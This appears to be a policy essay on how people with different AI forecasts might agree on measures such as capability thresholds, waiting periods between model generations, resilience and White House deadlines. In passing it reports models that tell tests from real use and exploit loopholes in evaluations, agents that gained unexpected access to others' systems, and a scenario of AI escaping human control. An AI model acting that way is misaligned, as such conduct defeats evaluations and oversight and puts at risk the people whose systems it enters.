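Waiting for better evidence to settle these arguments could be risky. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma", in which AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. Over 100 experts contributed to the report, which makes no policy recommendations.

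Amodei thought the pause people proposed in 2023 came too early to make much sense, because models couldn't yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. In his view, researchers could have done little with the extra time, since studying the risks of misaligned AI on those models would have been like studying human psychology through "experiments on bacteria". He thinks today's models are so informative that an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the danger.

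The report also shows how quickly evidence can go out of date. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote in it that AI agents could reliably do some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. By May, METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate was about three hours. The two figures may define reliability differently, and the earlier one probably describes models from 2025, but a government that had based a rule on the February figure would have had to revise the rule within months.

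Waiting can still be the best choice if a warning will come in time. Suppose the two planners could delay the measure costing 6 until they knew whether AI was arriving early. The planner who puts the chance of early arrival at 60% would gain 0.6 × (20 − 6) = 8.4 on average by waiting, compared with 6 by acting now. The planner who puts it at 10% would gain 1.4 instead of losing 4. Both should wait, so they no longer disagree about what to do.

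Whether the two planners agree depends on how reliable the warning is. If there is more than about a 29% chance that the warning comes too late, the planner with the 60% forecast should act now, while the planner with the 10% forecast should still wait. Better warnings can therefore lead both planners to the same decision without changing either forecast. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers around the world, says that governments can help by setting up reporting from frontier developers that generates evidence about risks.

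### Capability thresholds

Most leading AI companies already have safety frameworks that set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger stated safety measures once a model reaches them. A company using a threshold has to find out whether its newest model can help someone make a biological weapon, but it doesn't have to predict when AI will gain that ability. Someone who expects the ability in 2045 can agree to the same threshold as someone who expects it next year, because the sceptic doesn't expect to pay for the safeguards until then.

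Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. Several also released models that year with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It made the model harder to steal and added filters against requests for help with weapons of mass destruction, although it hadn't established that the model had crossed the threshold. Adding safeguards when tests can't rule out a danger makes a late response less likely, but some of those safeguards will turn out to be unnecessary.

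Thresholds still require some forecasting, because safeguards take time to build. Suppose a company needs six months to prepare, the dangerous ability appears at a certain time horizon, and horizons double every four months. The company should start preparing when its models reach about a third of that horizon. If horizons start doubling every two months, a warning set at that level gives only three months' notice, and the company should have set it at an eighth. People who disagree about AI in 2040 can still agree on a threshold, but they need similar expectations for the next year.

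Late detection is the most serious objection. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could escape notice before release. The threshold can also be hard to measure even without deception. METR thinks it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If so, the clearest public warning, in November, came almost four months late.

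Commercial pressure makes this worse, because the company that loses money when a model crosses a threshold usually also decides whether the model has crossed it. Amodei wants the government to be able to block both the release of dangerous models and their training or use inside companies. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project agrees that the government should have this power but expects constant disputes about how to use it, since the science of risk assessment is still poor. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, which a regulator could enforce without judging how dangerous each model is. But people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous would also disagree about how strict the cap should be.

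### Building the means to slow down

Another approach is to prepare for a slowdown before deciding whether to have one. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao.

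One argument is that the world may need a way to slow AI development, because it is hard to predict how much automating AI research will speed up progress. Today nobody could slow all frontier AI development, because the technical and governance tools don't exist, and competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

Developing ways to check what other companies and countries are training costs much less than stopping training. The planner whose estimate is 10% could therefore support the letter and still oppose a slowdown. The two planners would have to argue about a slowdown again when someone proposed using the tools, but by then they would probably have better evidence. A sceptic might reasonably worry that governments with the power to slow AI down would use that power too soon or for too long.

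#### From the September calls to the November plan

In September, Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development in three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to employees', companies in democracies would coordinate on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Martin reports in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within 24 hours that development should slow down.

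Amodei's November plan for US legislation adds a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend, before a company could use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. A 90-day wait would limit a company to about four rounds a year of using a new model to help build the next. A 60-day wait would allow at most about six rounds, and a 14-day wait about 26.

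The waiting period can appeal to people who disagree about dates. If each generation of models takes a year to develop anyway, the wait adds little delay. It has the most effect if generations start arriving every few weeks, when people would most need time to check them. However, the previous model could continue research during the wait, and a company might avoid the rule by improving its models in steps too small to count as "significantly greater capabilities".

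Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and delayed the start of its next model's main training run by at least six weeks, from November to January. The table gives Lifland's median estimates of how far these measures would push back the arrival of AI that fully automates AI research and of AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
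|---|---|---|
| 60-to-90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland assumed that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every improvement in a model, an assumption he calls generous. The estimates are very uncertain, and they come from a group whose forecasting models had recently underestimated how fast AI research was speeding up.

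Lifland expects the six-week training delay to push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Amodei called the same delay "very substantial", as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. They may be measuring different things. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while the training run waits, so the company loses less than six weeks of progress. The delay also let it move staff to security work and fix over 18,000 security problems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Those fixes could be worthwhile even if the delay hardly changes when dangerous AI arrives.

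#### Objections from both sides

Some critics think these measures are far too weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström supposes that six more generations of models would be enough for AI to escape human control. A 14-day wait for each generation would then gain only 84 days. He thinks a company that may be about to destroy the world should stop, whatever its competitors do. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, longer than the US lead over China, and so will probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research now and try to negotiate one. Amodei thinks such a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

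Competition is the main obstacle even to a modest slowdown. The Straits Times partly attributes the gap between Anthropic's 14 days and Amodei's proposed 60 to 90 days to investor pressure. AI shares fell in the week after the September calls. Martin describes the companies' position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage.

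The solution depends on whether this is a true prisoner's dilemma. In a true one, each company would do better by racing even if it knew the other had slowed down, so the government would have to punish companies that raced. If each company would rather slow down as long as the other did, outside evaluators who could confirm that both had slowed down might be enough. The leaders' statements fit the more hopeful case, but a company that intended to cheat would have good reason to make the same statements.

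The opposite criticism is that the plan goes too far and serves the companies proposing it. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. Regulatory capture means companies shape regulation for their own benefit, for example by supporting rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. If testing and audits cost a company $100 million a year, that would be about 0.15% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in September but 20% of the revenue of a start-up earning $500 million.

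This criticism is stronger for some parts of the plan than for others. Mandatory audits could protect large companies if small ones also had to undergo them. The waiting period would mainly affect companies that advance the frontier, including Anthropic, so it is an unlikely way to protect a leading company. But slower progress could benefit an established company if it made customers less likely to switch.

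### Resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit and recover from harms that nobody can predict precisely. They would strengthen existing defences against threats such as cyberattacks and pandemics, and they support incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They oppose most attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few developers, because they think such restrictions are hard to enforce and make society too dependent on those developers.

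Many of these measures have large benefits whether powerful AI arrives in 2028 or 2058. Better computer security, for example, protects hospitals from criminals who already attack them. People who put the chance of early AI at 1% and people who put it at 90% can therefore both support such measures. The measures also work even if nobody notices in time that a particular model has crossed a threshold.

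One objection comes from Narayanan and Kapoor's own view that organisations take decades to adapt to new technology. If that is true, hospitals and power companies will also be slow to adopt better defences, while an attacker can use a new model as soon as it is available. Resilience could then be a good policy if progress is slow but inadequate if it is fast. AI may help defenders catch up, but only if they are allowed and able to use it quickly.

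Resilience also works best for harms that society can recover from, and it can't repair a permanent loss of control over AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think such a loss is unlikely because people can limit the power they give AI systems, but people who expect superintelligence soon doubt that those limits would hold. The two sides can therefore agree on better cybersecurity and still disagree about releasing powerful open-weight models, which gives defenders more tools but can't be undone once people have downloaded them. Unlike their support for better defences, Narayanan and Kapoor's opposition to restrictions depends on their forecast.

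Governments can combine resilience with the other approaches. Bengio and colleagues discuss societal resilience alongside companies' safety practices, and Kapoor and Narayanan contributed to their report.

### The White House deadlines

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord uses calendar dates instead of capability thresholds. It originally gave no deadlines, but the White House published some on 3 December, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

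By 31 December, each company has agreed to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance. The controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

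None of these deadlines depends on a forecast of what the next models can do, and OpenAI's agents had already gained unexpected access to other people's systems in July. The measures are also inexpensive for companies of this size, so the planner at 10% has little reason to object. Because the dates are fixed, nobody can argue about whether a model has triggered them.

But the accord's deadlines won't move if progress speeds up. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will double about once between the signing of the accord and its last deadline. The commitments are also voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves". Stan points out that the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. Anthropic plans to start training its next model in January, and its auditor doesn't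 have to reach any conclusions by then.
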